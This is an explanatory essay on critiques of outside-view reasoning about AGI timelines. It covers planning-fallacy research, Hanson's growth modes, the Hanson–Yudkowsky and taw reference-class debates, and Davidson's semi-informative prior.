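# Critiques of outside-view reasoning about when AGI will arrive

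## Inside views, outside views and the question of when AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. No system is yet generally accepted as AGI, and forecasters have long tried to predict when one will be. Their forecasts are called timelines. A timeline is most useful as a probability distribution (say, a 10 percent chance by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2045), because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

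There are two broad ways to forecast when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who takes an inside view works from the particulars: what today's systems cannot do, how fast computing power and algorithms are improving, how much money is being invested, and how these might combine to produce AGI by some date. A forecaster who takes an outside view sets those particulars aside and picks a set of similar past events, called the reference class. She then finds how often the outcome she cares about occurred in that class, which is the base rate. To estimate how long something will take, she looks at how long it took in the other cases.

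An entry on the forum LessWrong, *inside outside view*, illustrates the two views with a project. Someone who can complete a fifth of the project each day expects to finish in five days, which is the inside view. If the same person remembers finishing every earlier project just before its deadline, and this deadline is thirty days away, the outside-view estimate is thirty days. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "outside view" for the use of statistics from similar cases, but the entry notes that people now apply it to looser kinds of reasoning too.

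Kahneman and Tversky wanted to explain why ordinary projects run late. The case for taking an outside view of AGI relies on their findings and those of later psychologists, so it matters what kinds of forecasts those findings covered.

### The curriculum team

The standard story comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team that was writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down how many months the team still needed to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum where none existed, and how long they had needed from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of them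 had given up. He couldn't think of any others that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a later telling of the story, Kahneman adds that the expert, Seymour Fox, had written down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. Fox knew the history of the other teams but had never connected it with his forecast for his own. The members had extrapolated from the two chapters they had already written, which turned out to be easier than the rest, and they could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that followed.

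Kahneman also says a forecaster should start from the base rate and then adjust for the particulars of the case. The base rate gives a "baseline prediction", the forecast to make about a case when one knows only its category. Asked to guess the height of an unknown woman in New York, a sensible person starts from the average for women in the city, and guesses higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. In the same way, Fox's remark that Kahneman's team was a little below average should have made its forecast slightly worse than the baseline of seven to ten years with a 40 percent chance of failure.

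The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman admits. The sample was only what one man could remember, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast "surely a fluke" that should not count in the method's favour. He relies instead on the general claim that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen. Much of the argument about AGI is over whether that condition is met.

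### Experiments on the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the habit of believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments on it with university students.

They began with 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. By telephone, each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, as well as dates that assumed everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7 percent met their best estimate, and only 48.7 percent met their worst-case date. The estimates were still informative, since students who expected to take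 longer did take longer (a correlation of 0.77), and almost all of the error came from optimism that the students shared.

Students also underestimated how long everyday tasks would take. They expected to finish academic work in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and they expected jobs such as fixing a bicycle to take 5.0 days but took 9.2. *Backward planning*, a paper on ways to correct this tendency, reports that later work has found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

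To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school assignment. About 74 percent of the thoughts they voiced concerned the future, nearly all of them plans for how the work would go. Only 7 percent concerned past experience. These students were 83.5 percent sure, on average, of finishing on time, and 43.6 percent of them did. Asked about earlier delays, they put their own down to passing and specific causes more than they did a friend's. A defender of outside views will recognise the move in anyone who grants that past forecasts of AGI failed and then explains why none of those failures bears on the current one. (The students chose which episodes to explain, so they may have picked delays that really were exceptional.)

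The fourth experiment tested the remedy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and had the computer log when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way for that to happen. In the fifth experiment, 123 other students acted as observers. Each predicted when one member of the first group would finish, after seeing that member's prediction along with their plans, past record or both.

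| Who predicted | Days predicted | Days taken | Done by predicted date | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Students who tied the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 |

Recalling the past had no effect by itself, much as Fox's knowledge of other teams had none until Kahneman asked about it. Connecting the past to the task removed the optimism, but students in the third group still missed by about as much as before (last column) because they were now as likely to guess too late as too early. The observers, who mentioned the students' histories far more often than the students did, overshot by 1.7 days.

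Another result is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on base rates. The students reported that they typically finished such assignments about one day before the deadline, but they finished this one several days before it. A forecaster who had applied the base rate directly would have been much too pessimistic, even though the reference class (short assignments with fixed deadlines) closely matched the task. Buehler and colleagues do not know why, and they conclude that they lack compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own past performance to make more accurate time estimates. The experiments do support the narrower claim that linking a forecast to past cases can remove systematic bias.

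### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Geopolitical forecasting provides better evidence on accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Each year forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or a training course of under an hour. Course topics included comparison classes (another name for reference classes), base rates, averaging and common biases.

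They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.08 if the event occurs (0.2² + 0.2²) and 1.28 if it does not (0.8² + 0.8²), so lower is better. Forecasters who received the probability training, which took less than an hour, beat the controls by 10, 12, 6 and 7 percent in the four successive years.

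It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), against 0.37 for trained forecasters who ticked no box and 0.49 for the control group. No other principle had a statistically significant link to better scores. Chang and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question, so a preference for easy questions should not explain the gap. But nobody assigned forecasters to use comparison classes, and those who ticked that box may have been better forecasters anyway. People could also have ticked boxes based on how a forecast had gone. Forecasts with the "post-mortem analysis" box ticked had the worst average score, 1.04, probably because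 people write post-mortems after they have got something wrong.

The first tournament also included an alternative course that taught forecasters to question assumptions, identify the main causal drivers and think through best and worst cases, which is much closer to an inside view. Forecasters who took it beat the controls by 11 percent, about the same as those who learned about probability.

Chang and colleagues draw a conclusion that defenders of outside views on AGI will welcome. They argue that the benefits extend to events that sceptics call one of a kind, and give as examples Greece leaving the eurozone in 2014 and Russia staying out of the Syrian civil war in 2015. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that uniqueness alone rules out base rates. Every event is unique if described in enough detail. But it is not hard to find other countries under financial strain or other powers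 deciding whether to intervene, and the tournament questions also resolved soon enough for the researchers to score them. (How forecasters of this kind have done on AI progress is a separate matter.)

### Why AGI is a hard case

The outside view's successes so far have come in areas with many finished cases. Theses, tutorials and questions about the next few months of world politics are numerous and short, and everyone can check the results. Large construction projects take longer, but plenty have been finished. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use of the outside view in planning a second tram line for Edinburgh, with cost data on transport projects going back 70 years. The LessWrong essay *Planning Fallacy*, which strongly favours the outside view, recommends asking how long similar projects took, but only when the new project is broadly similar to a class of earlier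 ones.

AGI probably does not meet that condition. The curriculum team could ask about teams that had finished, but AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have no past arrivals to average and cannot check whether a method tends to predict arrival too early or too late.

Forecasters also differ on what would count as AGI. One forecaster may accept a system that passes a fixed list of tests. Another may require a system that can do any desk job as well as a strong professional, and at lower cost. Some prefer to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two people could agree about every fact of AI progress and still give dates many years apart because they are forecasting different things.

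Chang and colleagues give an example from outside AI of how much such choices can change a base rate. In 2003 US intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. No recorded assessment mentioned a base rate. Around that time about 4 percent of countries (8 of 194) had, or probably had, nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the figure to about 13 percent (26 of 194), and then restricting the count to the Middle East raises it to about 17 percent (3 of 18). Changing the outcome and then the reference class therefore quadrupled the base rate. The choice hardly mattered in this case, because any of the three base rates should have made a nearly certain analyst hesitate.

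The choice of reference class matters more for AGI because the proposed comparisons differ so much. Forecasters have likened AGI to the coming of farming and of industry, to ambitious research goals in other sciences, to the spread of technologies such as electricity, and to the evolution of the human brain. Farming and industry make a class of only two cases, and they are examples of a change in the rate of economic growth. Research goals are far more numerous, and a forecaster could use the share that scientists reached within some number of years. Electricity bears on how long an invention takes to change the economy, not on when someone will invent it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain and was not directed at a goal. School assignments resemble one another more than any of these cases resembles AGI, and even their base rate was misleading.

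It is also unclear which way to correct. The planning fallacy applies to people predicting their own work, so it gives some reason to discount short timelines from researchers who are trying to build AGI themselves. Observers in the fifth experiment made the opposite error, overestimating how long the work would take, and most people with an opinion on timelines are observers. AGI will also arrive only once, if it does, so a method that removes the average bias across many forecasts without reducing the error in each one would help less here than in a planning office with hundreds of projects.

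Critics of outside views on AGI argue that its arrival is not one of a series of similar events, so past outcomes cannot settle its odds. They also argue that knowledge of how AI progress works should outweigh loose analogies, and that appealing to the outside view can be false modesty. The main defence of outside views is that detailed models and their builders tend to produce overconfident forecasts, which a comparison with past cases can reveal.

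## Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of a reference class, 2008–2010

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They mostly discussed what would happen after machines could match human minds. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that a company called UberTool was about to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains. He thought a single AI project could get that far ahead if its system learned to improve itself, whereas Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together.

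They also disagreed about method, in a way that bears directly on timelines. Hanson took his expectations from the history of economic growth. Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide to a change in the kind of mind doing the inventing. In 2010 a LessWrong author with the username taw, who like Hanson claimed to be taking the outside view, reached the opposite conclusion to Hanson's, that nothing dramatic was coming.

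All three writers use the word "singularity", which has several meanings. Here it means a sudden break with earlier trends, usually one caused by AI.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything the world produces) from two million BC to the present. For most of that span, the estimates are effectively guesses about population, since people lived close to subsistence and output rose roughly in step with their numbers.

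Hanson found that the data were described well by a few periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. In each mode, the economy doubled at a regular interval until a faster mode took over. For the time before humans, he measured growth by the size of the largest animal brains, though he grants that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | 15 years divided by that speed-up |
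|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times | 5.3 weeks |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times | 2.9 weeks |
| Industry | about 15 years | 57 times | 13.7 weeks |

If the next jump were as large as one of the earlier ones, as the last column assumes, the world economy would go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every 3 to 14 weeks.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, lists the same four doubling times but gives Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks, which does not follow from them. Hanson did publish similar figures, but he got them from a different model of the same data.

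The doubling times in the table come from a model that adds the modes together. Each term grows at its own constant rate, and a faster term starts out too small to notice but eventually dominates the slower ones. Such a sum switches quickly from one mode to the next. The industrial revolution was more gradual, so to fit it Hanson had to add a term with a doubling time of 58 years, which was the largest term from 1730 until 1903. He could not find a natural interpretation for it. If it counts as a mode, growth after farming sped up by about 15 times and then by about 4 times, instead of by 57 times at once. If the next jump were the size of the smaller one, the new doubling time would be about four years.

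Hanson's preferred model lets some transitions be slower than others. If two modes have outputs x and y, total output is

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where a is a number that he estimates from the data. When a equals 1 this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. His estimates are 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Because the formula allows for a slow industrial revolution, Hanson no longer needs the 58-year term. The doubling times become 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. In this model, the economy of 2000 was doubling only every 15 years or so because it was still partway through the change.

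The same arithmetic now gives a shorter next doubling time. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by speed-ups of about 152, 246 and 144 times gives 2.2, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson rounds a little differently and gets 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3. These results are the source of the "one to two weeks" figure. Pairing that figure with the 15-year one combines the output of one model with the input of the other.

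Hanson gives yet another range, a week to a month, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article in IEEE Spectrum. He says that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times. That would cut a 15-year doubling time to between 3 and 13 weeks, so he may again have had the shorter starting point in mind.

Doubling every three months would be about as astonishing as doubling every two weeks, so none of this matters much to someone who only wants to know whether the future might be very strange, but it does affect how far to trust the method. Although the three values between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks look impressively consistent, the two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, and the plain sum allows doubling times from about three weeks to four years.

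The preferred model has also done worse at prediction. When Hanson fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the plain sum forecast that world product would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model forecast 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry too late. Fitted to the full data, it puts the midpoint of that transition in 2020. Growth at the midpoint should be the average of the farming and industrial rates, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. World product actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

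Hanson warns that his timing estimates are less reliable than his growth rates, so the transition may just come later than he estimated. But the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, and the forecast of a one-to-two-week doubling time starts from that figure.

### When the next mode would begin

Hanson estimates when the next mode will begin by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In IEEE Spectrum, he counts nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next mode overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as many as animal brains went through before humans appeared, the next mode would begin around 2075.

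In the 2000 paper, Hanson tries several ways of counting and gets sample dates from 1963 to 2162, some of which had passed before he wrote it. In the May 2000 version, he found it hard to avoid concluding that a dramatic change was likely within a century if one took the model seriously. In the December version, he said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear in that time. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, he put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

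The series contains no information about AI, so even a firm date for the next growth mode would not be a timeline for AGI. Hanson connects the two with a separate argument. He says an invention that improves one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy much, but one that could replace human labour might, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He thought the best chance of such machines within a century was brain emulation, which is software that copies a scanned human brain in detail. Firms could build emulated workers much faster than parents can raise human ones, and the emulated workers would keep getting cheaper as computers did.

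This is a fairly detailed inside view. The leading AI systems of the 2020s came from training neural networks on data, without brain scans. The size of the jump in growth and its very loose date come from the outside view, while the claim that AI will cause the jump comes from the inside view. If the inside view is wrong, AGI could arrive without a jump in growth, or growth could jump for some other reason.

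The forecast also depends on seeing the past as a handful of jumps, but the same history can look smoother. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the latest had taken more than 20. None was more than three times as fast as the one before, whereas Hanson, who also used estimates by DeLong, found a 57-fold jump.

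Roodman fits a single curve in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Without random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate equals s·yᴮ, where y is world product and s and B are constants. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before (2^−0.55 ≈ 0.68). These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. The median date in Roodman's full model is 2047.

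Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, and that output might collapse or greatly increase, with AI as the most plausible cause of an increase. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson also tried a similar curve on his own data. It reached infinity in 2004 and fitted much worse than his growth modes, with an average error of 10 percent.

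Hanson and Roodman agree that a great acceleration this century would fit the long historical record. But Roodman's curve has no separate jumps, so there is no class of past jumps from which to predict the next one. The choice of curve therefore determines what counts as a case before anyone chooses among reference classes.

### Yudkowsky's case for mechanism

Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend after its cause had changed. His example was Moore's law, in the loose sense that computers double in power every 18 months to two years. Human engineers, who thought at the speed of human neurons, kept that trend going. If AI engineers took over and thought a million times faster, someone who kept extending the graph would still expect the next doubling to take 18 months, even though each AI engineer could do 1.5 million years' worth of human thinking in that time. Yudkowsky was willing to say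 that progress would speed up, however long Moore's law had held, but not by how much or whether growth would still be exponential.

Yudkowsky called this the "weak inside view". It is weak because it yields only rough qualitative conclusions, such as that a much stronger cause should have a larger effect. He would trust it over a trend only when it was based on causes deeper than the trend and the argument was heavily one-sided.

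Economists know a version of this worry as the Lucas critique, which Yudkowsky later used to support his position. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a regularity can fail when the structure that produced it changes. Suppose unemployment has usually been lower in years of high inflation. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and employers will come to expect the inflation and allow for it in wages and prices, and the old relation will break down. Similarly, all the evidence for Moore's law comes from a period when human engineers designed the chips, so the law may not hold once machines design them.

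The Lucas critique is a strong objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of AGI, but it less clearly defeats Hanson's argument, because his series consists of changes in structure. He assumes that the next break will be about as large as the earlier ones, not that the industrial growth rate will continue. Yudkowsky reasonably asked why the earlier transitions happened, why they were of similar size, and whether the same causes are still at work. Hanson's paper offers only a sketch of an answer, which is that a new mode may become possible when the economy reaches a certain scale. Human brains also did the inventing throughout the farming and industrial modes, so neither transition shows what happens when something else does it.

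Reasoning from mechanism also had problems. One reader pointed out that engineers were already using computers to design chips, and that this help had only kept the doubling time from getting longer, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. The Lucas critique gives a reason to think a trend may break, but it can't be used to tell whether progress will speed up or slow down.

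Another reader complained that predictions without dates are impossible to refute. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem, but he did not know when AI would begin to improve itself and saw no point in pretending that he did. His argument therefore implied very little about timelines. Hanson told Yudkowsky that it was nearly time to set out the analysis behind his belief that hand-coded AI was likely within a few decades. That belief was the actual forecast, and the thought experiment about fast engineers did not support it because it assumed the AI had already been built.

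### Beliefs in a coming new world

taw (2010), in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, could not see why so many LessWrong readers expected a singularity. To taw it belonged with all other "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a huge class with a success rate of 0 percent. Belief in nearly omnipotent beings had the same record. So taw assigned a very low probability to the singularity and invited readers to find a class in which superhuman AI did well, or to explain when outside views fail.

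Some readers answered that new worlds had arrived, most obviously with the industrial revolution. taw replied that such changes were slow and cumulative, while believers in a singularity expected something sudden. This reply keeps the success rate at 0 percent only by excluding the successes from the reference class. With that distinction, the argument also loses most of its force against AGI, which could arrive gradually.

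Yudkowsky thought taw's rule amounted to saying that "nothing ever happens for the first time". Before the Wright brothers flew, powered aeroplanes had as bad a record as perpetual motion machines. Yudkowsky argued that people could have told the two apart in advance, and the thread contains the reasons: birds fly, and physics gives independent grounds for thinking that perpetual motion is impossible. Someone who only counts past failures has to treat the two alike. This argument seems right, and it is probably the best short one for reasoning from mechanism in the exchange.

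A commenter called CronoDAS replied that it isn't hard to produce a good-sounding argument for almost anything, and that people outside a field often can't tell a sound argument from a bad one. Arguments about flying machines are easy to judge now because everyone knows that the machines worked.

Another commenter, Roko, argued that reference classes work because things that look alike on the surface usually share hidden features, which determine what happens to them. The method fails when things look alike but don't share those features. His example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It resembles religion because it promises a very long life, but it also resembles heart transplants because it is a medical procedure with a scientific theory behind it. A forecaster who puts it in either class has already judged which features will determine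 its outcome.

Yudkowsky jokingly replied to taw by assigning his scepticism to the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", giving that class a success rate of zero, and writing "PONG". He was playing what he called reference class tennis, in which each player answers the other's class with a new one. In his follow-up post he offered another class, which grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point when human designers joined evolution as a source of design. Anyone who expected business as usual before those events would have been hopelessly wrong.

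He did not want anyone to accept this class either. He wrote that if an AI took off on its own, people would say afterwards that it had resembled the origin of life. If the world economy accelerated, they would compare it to the rise of farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare the whole business to an old prophecy of the apocalypse. Each analogy would seem obvious once the result was known, which does not help a forecaster beforehand.

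Hanson's class and taw's class also contain different kinds of things. Hanson's contains only transitions that happened, so it can suggest how large the next one might be but not how likely it is to occur, because failed attempts aren't in the data. taw's class contains predictions, and after the narrowing it contains only failures. A forecaster who wants the probability of AGI by some date needs a class that could have included both successes and failures.

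### Many draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky returned to the example of homework to find out where outside views deserve trust. Suppose a student planned to finish each of her last three assignments nine or ten days early but finished them only a day or two early, and now says this time will be different. If hundreds of other students have behaved the same way, it is reasonable to ignore her claim.

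Yudkowsky's reason is that the past assignments are as similar to the new one as they are to one another, and much the same forces seem to produce the outcome each time. Predicting the next assignment is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. He would treat an outside view as decisive only under conditions like these.

Hanson's growth modes fail this test. There are only four, one is measured by brains instead of output, and a machine that redesigns itself differs from the invention of farming in many ways. Yudkowsky also denied that experiments on planning could make up for having so few cases, since those experiments do not show that forecasters should use only four doubling times as evidence about AI.

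Yudkowsky's test is strict, though. One commenter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and that experts who relied on one big theory did especially badly. Political crises are not draws from a single barrel, and neither were the tournament questions on which Chang and colleagues linked the use of comparison classes to better scores. A class that fails the test may still contain useful evidence, but it shouldn't end the argument.

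Hanson replied under the post that he had never tried to end the discussion. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that the growth series was only one of his responses. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to do so, but objected to a 2008 passage in which Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception. He also objected to Hanson's suggestion there that people prefer inside views because they want to show off what they know. If giving a causal argument is treated as a sign of vanity, people can still make one, but nobody will take it seriously.

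Hanson went on to say that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecast's abstractions are. An abstraction is any concept that picks out some features of a case and ignores the rest. Outside views tend to use concepts that describe surface features and that people have found useful in many settings, such as "world product", which economists have long measured and used. Inside views tend to use concepts about internal workings, such as "self-improving", and to need longer chains of inference.

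Yudkowsky asked how the debate was supposed to proceed once one side had claimed that its abstractions were closer to the surface. He preferred to describe the underlying events without their labels and see how much they implied about the future. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI sounded weak when described this way. Hanson suggested that each side should say what its concepts leave out, why leaving it out seems reasonable, and how other people have fared when using the same concepts. Yudkowsky did not object to this.

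This is a better way to argue than asking whose view is the outside one, but it doesn't clearly favour Hanson. World product is a well-grounded concept, but his forecast of the next growth mode also depends on the concept of a "growth mode". That concept is not well grounded, because Hanson says that, as far as he knows, nobody had formally modelled long-term history as a sequence of growth modes before. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on "intelligence" as something a system could use to gain more of it, and in 2010 no one had a track record with that concept either.

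A commenter in the same thread argued against the distinction. An ideal reasoner would use all the evidence, the commenter said, so taking the outside view can only mean deliberately ignoring some of it to compensate for flaws in human thinking, and anyone who recommends this should first show that the flaw is present. Hanson answered that both views are incomplete, that each concentrates on some of the considerations, and that people can't be warned against overusing one kind of evidence unless it can be discussed separately. That seems fair, but it doesn't meet the commenter's demand, because experiments on optimism about homework are weak evidence that people overestimate the chance of AGI.

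### One forecast and three classes

Some invented numbers show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that AGI will arrive by 2060 and has gathered three sets of past cases. The right-hand column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate, assuming the cases are independent.

| Reference class (invented counts) | Successes | Base rate | Range for the true rate |
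|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–2% |
| Hard research goals with a deadline | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| Turning points that upset all earlier trends | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16–100% |

The prophecies don't justify a probability of exactly zero, because a run of 200 failures would still occur about 13 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent. The two turning points justify even less confidence, because two successes in a row would be unsurprising if the true rate were one half. A bigger problem than the small samples is that the range for prophecies doesn't overlap with either of the others, and collecting a thousand more prophecies would not bring them closer together.

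Combining the classes doesn't solve the problem. The average of the three base rates is 43 percent. Pooling all the cases gives 5 successes in 212, or 2.4 percent, because the prophecies outnumber everything else. To choose between 43 and 2.4, the forecaster has to decide how relevant each class is to AGI, and none of the counts can settle that. (Treating every year of AI research as a separate trial gives yet another kind of class, with choices of its own.)

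Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies do not show which class to use. Hans Reichenbach, who thought of probabilities as frequencies, recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. An insurer can follow that advice by narrowing the class from women to women of fifty, then to women of fifty who smoke, and stopping when it runs short of records. With AGI, the narrowest class is empty, and each broader class adds cases that are less like AGI.

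The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem troubles every account of probability, not only those that define it as frequency. Someone who counts equally possible cases must first decide how to divide up the possibilities. If probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim, one must decide which evidence to include. If it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, the answer depends on how one describes the set-up. An account on which probability is only personal confidence can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of opinions, but then it gives a forecaster no guidance. If it also requires her opinions to match known frequencies, she has to say which frequencies.

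Hájek proposed treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. In the invented example, the two probabilities would then be 30 percent given that AGI is a hard research goal and 0 percent given that it is a prophecy. These do not contradict each other, but the forecaster still has to decide which to act on.

Inside views also depend on which past cases one chooses. When Yudkowsky says that faster thinkers would make faster progress, he is presumably generalising from cases in which more or quicker thought sped up research. A critic can choose other cases, such as the evidence Roodman discusses that the returns to research spending have been falling for a century. Similarly, anyone building a detailed model of AI progress has to choose which years to use when estimating how fast chips and algorithms improve.

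An inside view can split the question into parts, some of which have plenty of data. Forecasters have decades of chip prices, for example, and two sensible people who choose different periods may get similar rates of change. The last step is much harder because no past cases show how much computing power or algorithmic progress is enough for AGI. A model builder has to rely on an analogy there, and others can dispute it just as they dispute Hanson's.

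The method as a whole belongs to a reference class too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested the class of people reasoning about matters far from everyday feedback. The commenter named several well-known thinkers who had made confident and contradictory claims about the singularity as examples of how badly such reasoning goes, and did not exempt Yudkowsky.

### Repairing the outside view

Readers who thought taw had chosen a bad reference class, but still wanted to use base rates, proposed two remedies. One was to restrict the class to predictions that came with a worked-out argument. If outside views are meant to catch overconfidence in detailed arguments, predictions that never had a serious inside view are irrelevant. This restriction removes religious promises of a new world and most of the other cases behind the 0 percent figure, but keeps predictions based on technology that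 is still remote.

This is an improvement, because it compares arguments about AGI with other arguments of the same general kind. But it wouldn't necessarily raise the probability much. taw had already mentioned the class of predictions based on remote technology, and thought its success rate was "ridiculously tiny", though perhaps above zero. Neither taw nor anyone who disagreed gave a count. People would also have to agree on which arguments count as worked out. Someone who finds the case for AGI persuasive will probably want a stricter standard for the rest of the class than a sceptic will.

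The other remedy, suggested by a commenter, was to collect a dataset of large, long-term forecasts about science and technology and record how they turned out. Someone who gives a speculative technology a 5 percent chance would conflict with the outside view only if substantially fewer than 5 percent of similar forecasts had come true. Even if every forecast in the dataset had failed, it would take at least 59 of them to rule out a true rate of 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

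The thread shows why a dataset was worth having, since both sides argued from their own lists of examples. A commenter called Larks listed cases in which the outside view had done well. People had repeatedly expected resources to run out, recessions to end capitalism or one party to hold power permanently, and each time the longer record was a better guide. Yudkowsky replied that these cases might be cherry-picked and offered his own list, which included nuclear weapons, powered flight, the moon landing and the internet.

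taw brought up the fall of the Soviet Union as an event that looks inevitable in hindsight but that nobody had predicted. Another commenter answered that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had given the Soviet Union ten years at most. Hanson asked whether this track record was documented anywhere. "Probably not," the commenter said, and after consulting a specialist he reported plenty of anecdotes, two people who had made a firm prediction (one of them more or less after the fact), and a number of policy experts who had quoted their own correct forecasts and left out the wrong ones.

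## Davidson's prior and whether AGI is a repeated trial

One way to get a large reference class for AGI is to treat each year of AI research as an attempt to build it. Researchers have been trying since a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, so there have been dozens of attempts, all of them failures. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used this record to make a forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI, and asks what that person should believe.

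Davidson's estimate is a prior, the probability a forecaster starts from before considering further evidence. He calls it "semi-informative" because it takes account of how other technologies developed but not of how AI works. Critics of outside views often object that AGI is not a repeated trial, and his report is useful for testing that objection because he specifies exactly what the trials are.

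### The formula

In the simplest version, every year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses f, the probability that the first year of effort succeeds, and counts n, the number of failed years so far. The chance that the next year succeeds is then

1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson's best guess for f is 1/300. There were 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. After another failure the chance for 2022 was 1 in 365, and so on down to 1 in 379 for 2036. The probability that all 16 years fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 363/379, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. (The full framework has another setting for how heavily each failure counts. Doubling that weight lowers the result to 3.6 percent.)

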